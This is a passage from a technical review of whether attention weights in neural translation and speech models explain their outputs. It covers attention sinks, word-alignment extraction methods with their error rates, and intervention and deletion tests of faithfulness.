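Cross-attention in a translation model faces the same constraint. In IBM Model 1, a word without a counterpart could link to the empty position 0, but ordinary cross-attention has no such position. Chen, Sun and Liu (2020), in *Mask-Align*, suspected that this is why full stops and end-of-sentence tokens collect so much weight. They added an extra position with its own learned key and value vectors and ignored it when extracting links. This reduced AER only from 28.4% to 28.3% in an ordinary model, but from 27.2% to 17.2% in a model that predicts each target word from the words on both sides of it. So the lack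 of an empty position may explain why weight collects on such tokens, but adding one isn't enough to bring attention closer to word alignment. In the ordinary model, words like *gentlemen* still depend on the prefix.

Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the network as a whole by limiting how much information the attention layers mix between tokens, since too much mixing makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. They changed one word of a prompt, for example from *greatest* to *best*, and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. Without the beginning marker, the change spread much further into the vectors of other tokens. Removing the marker may disturb the model in other ways, so the sink may not explain the whole difference.

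Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of ablation that the translation study lacks, but on language models. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, they looked for heads that do nothing on a given input. They scored every head in 14 models in 12 ways, set the outputs of the most inactive-looking heads to zero, and measured accuracy on a multiple-choice test. When they chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could remove 4.6% of heads on average before accuracy fell by more than 1%. With the best of their other scores for each model, they could remove 12.2%. Choosing the best score after seeing the results inflates the second figure somewhat, but one score, the length of a head's output relative to other heads in its layer, was best for 8 of the 14 models. The gap was largest in the OLMo-2 models. In one of them, they could remove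 only 1.5% of heads when choosing by attention to the first token, but 19.5% when choosing by output length. This means that, in Ferrando and Costa-jussà's argument, the small output is better evidence of an idle layer than the large weight on the final token.

A sink can also carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) studied models that process images and found two kinds of head that produce the same pattern of attention. In some, the sink has a near-zero value vector and the head does nothing. In others, the value vector has normal length, so the sink broadcasts the same information to every position. They told the two kinds apart by intervening. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value vector, or removing the attention to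 the sink, changed the representation much more. Setting a broadcasting sink's value vector to zero caused a large change. Swapping in the sink's value vector from another image changed the representation much less than setting it to zero did, so the broadcast information seemed to be mostly the same for every image. For models that handle both images and text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output.

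When attention weight falls on an uninformative token, a heat map alone therefore doesn't show that the model ignored its input. Ferrando and Costa-jussà supported that reading with the value vectors. Without them, the same heat map could mean that the token supplies something every word needs.

The issue also arises in current translation systems, because many of them are language models without separate cross-attention. The source sentence is part of the prompt, so the model divides its attention among the source, the instructions and the translation so far. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes some heads that concentrate on the source words and others that concentrate on markers of the task, such as the name of a language or a colon. The choice of a translated word depends on the name of the target language in the instructions, but no annotator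 would link the two.

*AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system uses attention to check whether a proposed word depends on part of the sentence that hasn't arrived yet. For each language pair, Fuxa and Macháček selected the eight heads of the model Gemma 4 whose largest weights on source words best matched word links from another language model. On their test prompts, an average of 17% of the attention went to the source sentence and 81% went to other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation already accepted. They treat this as a normal consequence of putting everything in one prompt. Their system looks only at the weights on the source, which is enough for deciding when to wait for more speech. If those weights were rescaled to sum to 1 and compared with human links, the heads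 might score well, but the score would not show that most of the attention went elsewhere.

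## Methods that lower the error rate, and what each shows about the model

From 2019 on, researchers found several ways to extract better word alignments from translation models than the attention weights give. Some methods leave the trained model unchanged and compute a different score from it. Others add a part and train it to link words, or train the model's own attention to reproduce an aligner's links. A low alignment error rate (AER) from an unchanged model shows that it learned word correspondences while learning to translate, but if part of the model was trained to produce links, a low AER may show only that this training worked.

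### Taking the value vectors into account

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* corrects for the length of the vectors that attention mixes. In one head, the score of source position $j$ for target word $i$ is

$$\|\alpha_{ij} f(h_j)\|, \qquad f(h_j) = h_j W^V W^O$$

where $W^O$ stands for the rows of the output matrix that apply to this head. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.05 gives a score of 0.035, and a weight of 0.3 on a vector of length 1 gives 0.30, so here the link goes to the word with the smaller weight. To combine heads, Kobayashi and colleagues add up the vectors before measuring the length, so contributions in opposite directions cancel.

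In their German-English Transformers, this lowered the AER of the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4% for output links and from 29.8% to 25.0% for input links. They attribute the gain mainly to special tokens like the end-of-sentence token, which have large weights but near-zero value vectors. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's results fit this explanation, since simply ignoring the final tokens lowered AER slightly further.

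The lengths of the weighted vectors can also help to choose a layer without human links. In the layer where these vectors were longest on average, input links had an AER of 25.0%, as good as the best layer, while output links had an AER of 83.0%. So the layer that takes the most from the source seems to retrieve mainly the counterpart of the word just read. Each score covers only one layer, so it doesn't show whether later layers use what this layer adds.

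### Gradients, with and without noise

Ding and colleagues wanted a score that depends on the output word, which attention weights computed before that word can't provide. They used saliency, which is based on how the output probability responds to changes in a source word. Their formula multiplies the derivative of the probability by the word's embedding $x_j$:

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{\partial P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x)}{\partial x_j} \cdot x_j$$

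This estimates how much the probability of $y_i$ would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the probability changes linearly. An older formula, from 2016, averages the absolute values of the derivative's components, so it ignores whether the source word raises or lowers the probability.

The sign matters in a sentence where the German *nur* ("only") has no counterpart in the English reference. In a convolutional model, the older formula gives *nur* a high score for the output word *should*. The newer one gives it a large negative score, meaning that *nur* made *should* less probable. Ding and colleagues count this as an advantage, because people link a word only to source words that support it. That is right for alignment, but linking each word to the source word with the highest score hides negative influences like this one, which someone would need to see to understand why the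 model didn't give *should* a higher probability.

A derivative also describes only very small changes. Suppose the probability of *book* stays at 0.9 while the embedding of *Buch* shrinks to half its length, and then drops to 0.1. The derivative at the start is zero, although removing *Buch* altogether would lower the probability by 0.8. To reduce this problem, Ding and colleagues used SmoothGrad, a technique from image recognition that averages the score over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

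$$\bar{\psi}_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \psi_{ij}(x + \varepsilon_m), \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They added the noise to the embeddings, with $n = 30$ and $\sigma = 0.15$. The table gives their error rates for German-English in a single direction, with forced decoding.

| Score | Convolutional model | Recurrent model | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 38.5% | 42.8% | 53.4% |
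| Absolute gradient (2016 formula) | 39.0% | 41.0% | 51.1% |
| Absolute gradient, smoothed | 40.7% | 39.4% | 36.4% |
| Gradient times embedding | 33.1% | 47.5% | 77.7% |
| Gradient times embedding, smoothed | 27.3% | 31.4% | 36.4% |

For comparison, Ding and colleagues list error rates of 21.0% for GIZA++ and 28.4% for fast_align. Smoothing more than halved the error rate of their formula on the Transformer. Averaging the attention weights over noisy inputs slightly raised their error rate, to 55.8%, so noise alone doesn't explain the improvement. Ding and colleagues attribute the good results to the sounder mathematics of their formula. This is plausible for the other two models, but on the Transformer the smoothed 2016 formula does equally well.

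They tuned $n$ and $\sigma$ for the Transformer on 30 sentences of the German-English test set and left those sentences in the evaluation. This probably improved the score very little, since 30 sentences are only 6% of the set and the inventors of SmoothGrad recommend the same $\sigma$. Using human links to judge the amount of noise is a bigger problem. With less noise the alignments were messier, and with more they became almost random. But each noise level measures the model's response to changes of a different size, and human links can't show which size matters for explaining a translation.

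None of these models was trained on alignment links, so the lower error rates are good evidence that translation models learn word correspondences, but much weaker evidence that saliency explains the output correctly. Ding and colleagues name three possible causes of the remaining errors: the model may not have learned the alignment, the method may fail to recover it, or the alignment itself may be ambiguous. They couldn't separate the three, and they advise against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods. They suggest simpler tasks with a clear right answer, such as subject-verb agreement.

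### Removing a source word

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, measured what happens when a source word is missing. Their prediction difference is

$$R_{ij} = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x^{(j,0)})$$

where $x^{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence with the embedding of word $j$ set to zero. If the probability of *book* falls from 0.9 to 0.1 without *Buch*, the score is 0.8.

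No real word has a zero embedding, so the model might respond unusually to one. Li and colleagues therefore also replaced the source word with random words, drawn according to their frequency, and averaged the results. The AER on Chinese-English was 41.7% with 50 random words and 41.8% with the zero vector. They suggest that the zero vector works well because training included dropout, which sets parts of the model's vectors to zero at random.

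Ding and colleagues' unsmoothed score is a linear estimate of this same difference. On the German-English test set, the difference itself gave an AER of 42.8%, compared with 77.7% for the estimate. The two groups trained their own Transformers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that the linear assumption fails badly in these models. Ding and colleagues also attribute the plain gradient's poor result to this failure.

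Li and colleagues also included a baseline that doesn't use the translation model. It links each target word to the source word it co-occurs with most strongly in the training corpus, measured by pointwise mutual information. On German-English, its AER was 53.0%, slightly better than the 54.0% for attention in the best layer of their six-layer Transformer, so an error rate at this level can't show that attention contains more than simple word statistics. On Chinese-English, attention did much better, with 45.2% against the baseline's 65.7%. Other studies of attention would be easier to interpret if they reported this baseline too.

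### Adding a trained part

Li and colleagues then trained an alignment model on top of the translation model. It scores each pair of words using their embeddings $x_j$ and $y_i$, the encoder vector $h_j$, and the final decoder vector $s_i$ from which the model predicts word $i$:

$$P(j \mid i) \propto \exp\left([x_j; h_j]^\top W \,[y_i; s_i]\right)$$

Training changes only the matrix $W$, which has about a million entries, and uses links from fast_align as the right answers. This gave an AER of 39.3% on German-English, better than the 42.8% for prediction difference.

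To see which words caused the errors, they also computed the prediction difference for words in the target prefix. They then split the target words into those that depended most on a source word (about 70%) and those that depended most on an earlier target word.

| Method (German-English) | All words | Words that depend most on the source | Words that depend most on the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
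| Prediction difference | 42.8% | 33.9% | 65.2% |
| Trained alignment model | 39.3% | 36.0% | 47.3% |
| fast_align | 27.1% | 22.6% | 38.5% |

The trained alignment model has a lower AER than prediction difference overall, but a slightly higher one on the words that depend most on the source. Its whole advantage comes from words like *gentlemen* after *ladies and*, where a source word explains the prediction least well. The same pattern appears on Chinese-English. Training on links taught the alignment model to find a word's counterpart even when the translation model relied more on something else.

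The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because Li and colleagues used prediction difference both to sort the words and to align them. If this measure underestimates the influence of the right source word, the target word is more likely both to end up in the prefix group and to get a wrong link. Words in this group are also harder to align in general, as the results for fast_align show.

Researchers can still use a trained alignment model to learn about a translation model if they keep the training links fixed and vary the translation model. Li and colleagues did this on Chinese-English with Transformers of one to six layers. AER fell from 54.5% with one layer to 38.9% with six, while BLEU rose from 36.5 to 47.0. All six alignment models learned from the same links, so the difference must come from the translation models. The better translation models seem to hold more information about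 word correspondence.

In 2019, Zenkel and colleagues added an attention layer on top of a finished translation model and, without using an aligner, trained only this layer to predict the next target word. The layer has no residual connection, so its prediction comes entirely from a weighted mixture of source vectors. When the next word is *gentlemen*, the layer has to attend to a source word that helps predict it, even if the translation model itself relies on *ladies*. The layer's attention weights had an AER of 31.5%.

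Because a finished translation already contains each target word, Zenkel and colleagues could adjust the weights of the extra layer to make that word more probable, using three steps of gradient descent per word. This lowered the AER to 26.6%, and merging both translation directions lowered it to 21.2%, about as good as GIZA++. However, when they started from random weights, the AER was 65.9%, and different random starts led to different alignments. The adjusted weights show one way the extra layer can produce the word, which may not be how the translation model produced it.

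In 2020 Zenkel and colleagues added a preference for neighbouring links. They slide a square of two source words by two target words over the attention matrix, add up the four weights in it and halve the sum:

$$\bar{A}_{j,i} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{j,i} + A_{j+1,i} + A_{j,i+1} + A_{j+1,i+1}\right), \qquad L_C = -\sum_i \log \max_j \bar{A}_{j,i}$$

If *the* puts all its attention on *das* and *book* puts all its attention on *Buch*, the square over these words has a value of 1 and adds nothing to the loss. If the attention for *book* is far away, the value is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Adding this loss lowered the AER of the extra layer from 34.2% to 27.8%. Adjusting the weights to fit the known target word lowered it to 21.5%, and adjusting them to fit the models for both directions at once lowered it to 17.9%. The resulting links were then used to train a version of the layer that sees the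 whole target sentence, which reached 16.0%, better than the 18.9% for GIZA++.

Zenkel and colleagues never changed the translation model's parameters. The model produced the same translations in the same way at an AER of 34.2% as at 16.0%, so the improvement gives no information about how it translates. The low error rate shows that the model's internal vectors contain enough information to recover most human links. The preference for neighbouring links comes from the researchers, who note that such links are very common in human alignments, especially between Indo-European languages.

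### Training the attention

In 2016, groups led by Mi, Liu and Chen trained attention on alignments by running a statistical aligner on the training corpus and penalising the translation model when its attention departed from the aligner's links. The effect on translation was mixed. According to *Leveraging Neural Machine Translation for Word Alignment* (2021), the Chen group's method helped most with rare and unknown words, which fits the larger gains that Ghader and Monz report for text full of product names. Ding and colleagues, citing Ghader and Monz, mention that such training occasionally makes a model lose important information. A model with a single attention mechanism may be especially vulnerable to this, because attention on the linked verb leaves less for a word like *nicht*.

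*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* mentions this kind of training as a way to get better alignments from attention. It might well have corrected the German-English model whose attention was one word off. But it would have produced a different model, and the new weights would not explain how the old one translated so well.

Garg and colleagues limited the interference to one head in the second-highest decoder layer of a Transformer. They added an alignment loss to the usual translation loss:

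$$L = L_{\text{translation}} - \frac{\lambda}{I} \sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $G_{ij}$ divides a weight of 1 equally among the source words linked to target word $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of alignment. The links came either from the model's own attention, averaged over the heads of that layer, or from GIZA++. After merging both directions, the German-English AER was 20.2% with the model's own links and 16.0% with those from GIZA++, whose own AER was 18.7%. Translation quality did not fall, possibly because 47 of the 48 heads in the standard configuration remained free to attend to anything useful.

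The same freedom makes the trained head a poor explanation. It affects the output only through the vector

$$\Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Big) W^O$$

where $W^O$ again means the part of the output matrix for this head. If training set this part to zero, the head would have no effect on the translation at all. Its weights $\alpha_{ij}$ would stay the same, and so would its AER. Nothing in the loss rules this out. Garg and colleagues even say that they trained a single head so that the model could either use it or rely more on the others. To find out which happened, one would have to switch the head off and see whether the translations change.

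Garg and colleagues also score weights from a separate run of the decoder. Predicting the next word's links is hard for a head that doesn't yet have that word as input, so they run the decoder twice. The first run hides the later target words, as in normal translation, and is used to train translation. The second run gives the head the entire target sentence and is used to train alignment. As with input links, the head already has *bought* as input when it links it to *gekauft*, so these weights played no part in choosing the word.

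Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that methods that train extra parameters or use reference alignments are no longer of interest for interpreting the model. This seems right for explanations of individual words. The methods are still useful for practical tasks, such as transferring bold type or a hyperlink to the correct words of a translation.

### The best aligners today

The lowest error rates now come from systems that don't examine how a translation model produced its output. *OmniAlign* compares nine aligners, of which BinaryAlign (2024) has the lowest AER, at 7.8% on German-English and 1.9% on French-English. The OmniAlign system reaches 11.0% and 2.7%. These figures cover only 208 German-English and 147 French-English sentence pairs, because the remaining pairs were used for training. The reduced German-English set doesn't seem to be easier, since GIZA++ has an AER of 20.6% on it.

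Both systems learned from human-annotated links, and BinaryAlign had a separate model for each language pair, so part of its advantage may come from learning the conventions of particular annotators. BinaryAlign did slightly worse than OmniAlign on five of six language pairs for which neither system had training links.

OmniAlign uses an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors but can't write a translation. It encodes the two sentences, compares every word vector in one with every word vector in the other, and keeps the pairs that are similar enough in both directions. This method can do well even with an encoder that wasn't trained on translations or word links. Multilingual BERT, which learned by filling in missing words in many languages, had an AER of 15.2% on the same German-English sentences when the vectors came from its eighth layer. In the studies above, the attention of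 unchanged translation models always had a higher error rate.

Results depend on how well the encoder suits the language. *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* compares three models with this approach. Their error rates on English-French range from 4.0% for an encoder trained to match sentences across languages to 11.7% for a Qwen model. For Piedmontese, which the encoder's training data did not explicitly include, Vico and Libovický got better alignments from a statistical aligner.

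One recent aligner, *TransAlign* (Ebing, Goldschmied and Glavaš, 2025), does use part of a translation model. It takes the encoder of NLLB, a multilingual translation model, and compares word vectors in the same way as OmniAlign. Without training on links, TransAlign had an English-German AER of 17.7%, slightly worse than the 16.4% for AccAlign, which uses an encoder built for comparing sentences. But TransAlign did 2.2 points better than AccAlign on German when Ebing and colleagues used the links to transfer labels from an English translation back to the original sentence. They attribute this to words with little meaning of their own, which count fully in AER but rarely carry labels.

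TransAlign uses NLLB's encoder to encode the finished translation as if it were another sentence to be translated. It doesn't use the decoder or cross-attention, so its links would be identical whether NLLB, a different system or a person had written the translation.

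## Changing the weights or the input to see whether the output changes

Interfering with a model can show what it relied on, which agreement with human links can't. In an intervention test, researchers change the attention weights, the input or an internal vector, keep everything else fixed, and run the model again. If the model wrote *book* because of *Buch*, removing *Buch* should make *book* much less probable, while removing *Gestern* should have little effect. Nobody has to decide which words correspond, so the test works just as well when the model mistranslates *gekauft* as *sold*.

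For attention, removing the source position with the largest weight shows whether the output depended on that position, and keeping only that position shows whether it was enough to produce the output. Researchers can also swap in a completely different set of weights. If the output stays the same, it didn't depend on the original weights in the way a heat map suggests. In 2019, researchers disputed how much can be concluded from such a result, mostly for models that classify texts.

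### Is attention an explanation?

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested both expectations on recurrent models for classifying texts, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

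For the first, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradients, and by the effect of leaving each word out. They compared the attention ranking with each of the others using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, τ averaged about 0.37 for gradients and 0.30 for leaving words out. For the second, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output probability by at most 0.01, and they often found very different ones. In one negative review, the original attention highlighted *waste*. With the weight moved to *was*, the model gave the same probability that the review was negative. They argue that *waste* and *was* can't both be responsible for the prediction.

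In some cases, changing the weights did change the prediction. This happened when a model decided from a hospital record that a patient had diabetes, presumably because a few words in the record are enough to show it.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) set a weight to zero instead of rearranging the weights, and scaled up the others so that they still summed to 1. Without this rescaling, the mixed vector would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training, and the model's output might be a poor guide to its normal behaviour. In models that classify a document by attending to its sentences, removing the largest sentence weight changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of documents. Redundancy explains part of this, since a question about sport may make its topic clear in several sentences.

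They also removed items one at a time, in order of attention or of gradient, until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order changed the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. They conclude that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the existence of other weights doesn't make the original ones unfaithful. A model computes its weights with parts that are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and picked new ones separately for each text, and nobody had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Some of the tasks were also unsuitable, because the model hardly needed its attention weights and scrambling them therefore couldn't show whether attention explains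 anything. On one set of news articles, a model with equal weights on all words scored 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention (1 is perfect).

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole models to match the original model's predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original's. This worked, although the new weights differed less from the original than weights chosen separately for each text, and they usually did badly when used to guide a second, simpler model. Because the training worked, Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that a researcher looking for the one true account of a prediction shouldn't expect attention to supply it.

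I think the two sides are partly defending different claims. The original weights correctly record how the model mixed its vectors, and no alternative weights can change that. But readers of a heat map usually also conclude that the prediction depended on the highlighted word, and the swapped weights cast doubt on that conclusion. Even then, an unchanged output doesn't settle whether the word contributed to the prediction. If nine judges vote unanimously to convict, changing any one vote leaves the verdict the same, even though each vote counted towards it.

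Translation is a better place to test attention, because translation models need it. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) made the attention weights equal in trained models. Text classifiers lost 3.9 points of accuracy on average, while a recurrent English-German translation model fell from 31.3 BLEU to about 2. When they trained the translation model with equal weights from the start, so that it could adapt to them, it still lost 10.4 BLEU points. They take this as evidence that attention can be interpreted in translation. The results show that the model needs well-chosen weights, but a drop in the quality of whole translations doesn't show whether any particular word depended on the source word with the largest weight.

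### Replacing the weights in a translation model

Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019), in *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how changing the attention weights affects individual words. They trained a recurrent German-English model with a single attention mechanism and let it translate a test set freely. At each step they altered the weights, checked whether the model would still produce the same word, and restored the weights before continuing. A change at one step therefore couldn't affect later words, as it could in the experiment by Vashishth and colleagues.

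In one sentence, the model put most of its weight on *verfügbar* when it wrote *accessible*, which is a correct translation. When Moradi and colleagues took all the weight off *verfügbar* and gave the largest share to *alle* ("everyone"), the model still wrote *accessible*.

The table shows how often the output word stayed the same after each change. Function words, which here include punctuation and the end-of-sentence token as well as words like *the* and *of*, made up 68% of the output.

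| Change to the attention weights | Function words kept | Content words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled at random, with the largest weight moved | 33% | 6% |
| Equal for all source positions | 53% | 11% |
| Largest weight removed | 52% | 15% |
| At least one of the three changes above | 68% | 21% |
| All weights set to zero | 9% | 0% |
| Only the last source position used | 20% | 2% |
| Only the position with the largest weight used | 71% | 83% |
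| Largest weight kept, the rest shared equally | 86% | 86% |

Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention weights can't reliably explain the model's decisions. Based on their figures, about 53% of all output words are reproduced by at least one of the three alternative weightings. They also point out that 68% and 21% are lower bounds, because they tried only three simple changes. A thorough search would find alternative weights for more words.

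The same table is also good evidence for attention-based explanations, at least for content words. Removing the largest weight changed 85% of these words, and keeping only that position preserved 83%. So the model usually needed the position that a heat map highlights most strongly, and that position was usually enough, although *accessible* is an exception.

The lower bound is on the share of words for which *some* other weights give the same output, however odd those weights are. Wiegreffe and Pinter would want to count only weights that the model might produce, and the share of words with such weights could be smaller than 68% or 21%.

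Odd weights can also mislead in the opposite direction. In training, the decoder received mixtures dominated by a few relevant vectors, and an equal mixture of a whole sentence may be unlike any of them. A change in the output may then come from the unfamiliar input rather than from the loss of the highlighted word. The row with all weights set to zero is the most open to this doubt. Only commas survived this change, from which Moradi and colleagues infer that even function words need some basic information about the source. They may be right, but the change also gives the decoder a vector of zeros, which Serrano and Smith rescaled their weights to avoid. Replacing the mixture with its average over many sentences would remove the information about this particular sentence and keep the vector closer to those the decoder received in training.

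One reason a word can survive is that the target prefix already determines it, as *ladies and* does for *gentlemen*. The heat map then explains little about the choice of word. Among frequent content words, *bit* survived 88% of the time, *course* 87% and *states* 73%, probably because they often completed phrases like *a little bit*, *of course* and *United States*. The end-of-sentence token survived 94% of the time, so Moradi and colleagues advise against using attention to find out why a translation stops too early.

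A second possibility is that the vectors at other source positions also carry the information. The model may then have used the vector at *verfügbar*, as the weights indicate, but been able to get the same information from the other vectors when it was removed. A third is that the output word became much less probable but remained the most probable choice. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 would count as no change if every other word stayed below 0.4. Serrano and Smith warn of the opposite problem. They consider changed decisions too coarse a signal for translation because almost anything might change the choice among tens of thousands of possible words. Recording the change in probability would deal with both problems.

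### Training a model to depend on its attention

In a second paper, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, turned this experiment into a score. They follow Jacovi and Goldberg in treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and in refusing to compare the weights with human links. Their score is

$$F = \frac{\text{output words that change under all three alterations}}{\text{all output words}}$$

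where the alterations are again shuffled weights, equal weights and the removal of the largest weight. A recurrent German-English model scored 76% on content words and 32% on function words.

The scores by word class resemble what Ghader and Monz found when they compared attention with human links. In their better model, the linked source words received 68% of the attention for nouns, 49% for verbs and 36% for particles. Moradi and colleagues' scores for the same classes are 63%, 47% and 13%. These are only three classes from different models, but they suggest that attention follows human links more closely for classes where the choice of word depends more on attention. This pattern does not carry over to single words, since attention on *nicht* may be what makes the model produce the right verb.

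Moradi and colleagues then trained the model to score higher. They first trained it normally, then continued with an extra term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{translation}} + \sum_{k} \lambda_k \log P(\hat{y}_i \mid y_{<i}, x, \alpha^{(k)})$$

Here $\hat{y}_i$ is the word the model predicts with its own weights, $\alpha^{(k)}$ is one of the three altered sets of weights, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much that alteration counts. Lowering this loss makes $\hat{y}_i$ less probable under the altered weights. The score rose to 89% for content words and 86% for function words, and BLEU rose slightly, from 24.9 to 25.2. A Czech-English model improved similarly.

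This model was trained on what the score measures, like the attention heads that Garg and colleagues trained on word links. The training used by Moradi and colleagues does at least act on the connection between attention and output, which a head trained on links may not have. But a network could also lower the loss by learning to detect unusual weights and output a different word, which wouldn't make its normal weights a better explanation.

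Two results suggest that the model did not take this shortcut. Training only on shuffled weights raised the share of function words that changed under equal weights from 48% to 97%, so the model had not merely learned to detect shuffling. Its translations also improved, which suggests that it used the source more. In one example, the original model translated a phrase meaning "hundreds of miles away in the north" as *hundreds of miles away from north america*, probably adding *america* because it so often follows *north*. The retrained model stopped at *away from north*. A completely different kind of alteration, kept out of training, would further test whether the model took the shortcut.

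They also tested whether sharper attention is more faithful. Penalising spread-out weights roughly halved the average entropy of the German-English attention, from 0.89 to 0.43, but the faithfulness score hardly changed. The model trained for faithfulness had slightly *more* spread-out attention than the original. A heat map with one bright cell per word is easier to read, but its sharpness is not evidence that the output depends on the bright cells.

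### Context mixing

The substitute vectors that may have preserved *accessible* exist because of context mixing, the spread of information between positions inside the encoder. After encoding, several vectors contain information about *Buch*, but a heat map still labels each vector with a single word.

Text classifiers show how much this matters, because they can work without an encoder that mixes information from different words. When Jain and Wallace tried a classifier that processes each word separately, the rank correlation between attention and gradients on movie reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Serrano and Smith compared recurrent encoders, which can carry information across the whole text, with encoders that see only a few neighbouring words and with models that have no encoder. The less the model mixed information, the fewer items they generally had to remove before the decision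 changed. Without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. They connect their result with Koehn and Knowles's German-English model, in which attention was off by one word.

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, attribute much of the dispute over classifiers to mixing and tried to reduce it. One of their methods penalises the distance between each encoder vector and the embedding of its own word. They report that this makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation. However, they define faithful weights as those that fall mostly on words a human reader would consider relevant, so their definition includes plausibility. If a classifier relied on an irrelevant word and its attention showed this, the attention would count as unfaithful.

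Papi and colleagues tried to measure the effect of mixing on cross-attention in models that transcribe or translate speech. They made two saliency maps for each output token. For the first, they blanked out random regions of the spectrogram, which shows the energy of the sound by time and frequency. For the second, they set random encoder vectors to zero. They repeated each procedure 20,000 times. If the encoder moves information around, attention should match the second map better, because attention operates on the encoder vectors.

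It did. With attention averaged over heads and layers, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.63 for the audio and from 0.52 to 0.75 for the encoder vectors, depending on the model, language and task. The table gives the results and squared correlations for English speech recognition.

| Model | Audio: correlation | Audio: squared | Encoder vectors: correlation | Encoder vectors: squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
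| English only | 0.58 | 33% | 0.75 | 57% |
| Multilingual, smaller | 0.63 | 40% | 0.71 | 50% |
| Multilingual, larger | 0.62 | 39% | 0.72 | 52% |

Papi and colleagues treat the difference between the two correlations as the effect of context mixing. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is not, because the two maps also differ in quality. The audio map has a frequency dimension that attention lacks, so they reduced it to the highest value in each stretch of time. When they used averages instead, the correlation with the same attention weights dropped from 0.57 to 0.46 on their development data. This drop is larger than the difference between the two maps' correlations for either multilingual model in the table.

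They call cross-attention "half explanation" in their title and write that it accounts for about 50% of the relevance of the input. This wrongly treats the correlation as a percentage. The usual measure of shared variance is the squared correlation, which for attention and the audio map is only 24% at the lowest correlation (0.49) and 40% at the highest (0.63).

Even the squared correlation doesn't measure how much of the relevance attention captures. Suppose only two of 100 time steps matter for a word, and they matter equally. Attention spread evenly over those two and six irrelevant steps covers everything that matters but has a correlation of only 0.48 with the correct map, while attention on just one of the two has a correlation of 0.70. The study shows that attention and saliency agree moderately and that context mixing accounts for only part of their disagreement, but we can't infer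 from it what fraction of the explanation attention provides.

### Deleting the audio step by step

A correlation with saliency is informative only if the saliency map is accurate, so Papi and colleagues also ran a deletion test. This test gradually removes the parts of the input that an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the output gets worse. The better the ranking, the earlier the output should deteriorate. Papi and colleagues blanked out the audio in steps of 5% and summarised the rise in transcription errors as a single score, with a maximum of about 100. A higher score indicates a better ranking.

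For the English-only model, attention scored 41.2. The saliency map scored 91.3 at full resolution and 52.9 when compressed to the same form as attention, with one value per stretch of time. The fair comparison is with 52.9, because attention of this kind has no frequency dimension and could not have supplied that detail, however faithful it was. Removing that dimension from the saliency map accounts for 38 of the 50 points between attention and the full map. The remaining 12 points are evidence that attention picks out the important moments less well than the saliency map does.

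Some of those 12 points may come from the design of the test, which favours saliency. The saliency method finds important regions by blanking out parts of the spectrogram, and the deletion test checks them the same way. Blanking may also change a model's output sharply because blanked audio is rare in its training data, and both the saliency map and the test would record that change as importance. Deleting the audio in random order would show how much damage blanking does by itself.

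The saliency map is an estimate from random samples rather than a record of what the model computed, and it changes with the way the samples are drawn. *SPES* (2024), which introduced the method, reports deletion scores for English speech recognition 21 and 28 points above those of two other methods that also disturb the input. Papi and colleagues therefore call their map a "silver reference", used because no gold reference exists.

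They have good reason to want a faster method. For the English-only model, the saliency maps took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the test set and collecting the attention weights took two and a half minutes. A fairer test of the faster method would delete encoder vectors in the order that attention ranks them. Neither context mixing nor the missing frequencies would then count against attention.

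## Whether human agreement and faithfulness rank explanation methods alike

Someone choosing an explanation method usually needs a ranking rather than an exact score. Alignment error rate (AER) would still be useful if it ranked methods in the same order as a good measure of faithfulness. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, checked this for four methods. To measure faithfulness, they trained a second model to predict the translation model's output using only the words that a method ranked highest. The two orders mostly agreed. But a similar test from 2026 ranks attention much higher than theirs did, so it's unclear which order AER should match.

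### Predicting the output from a few words

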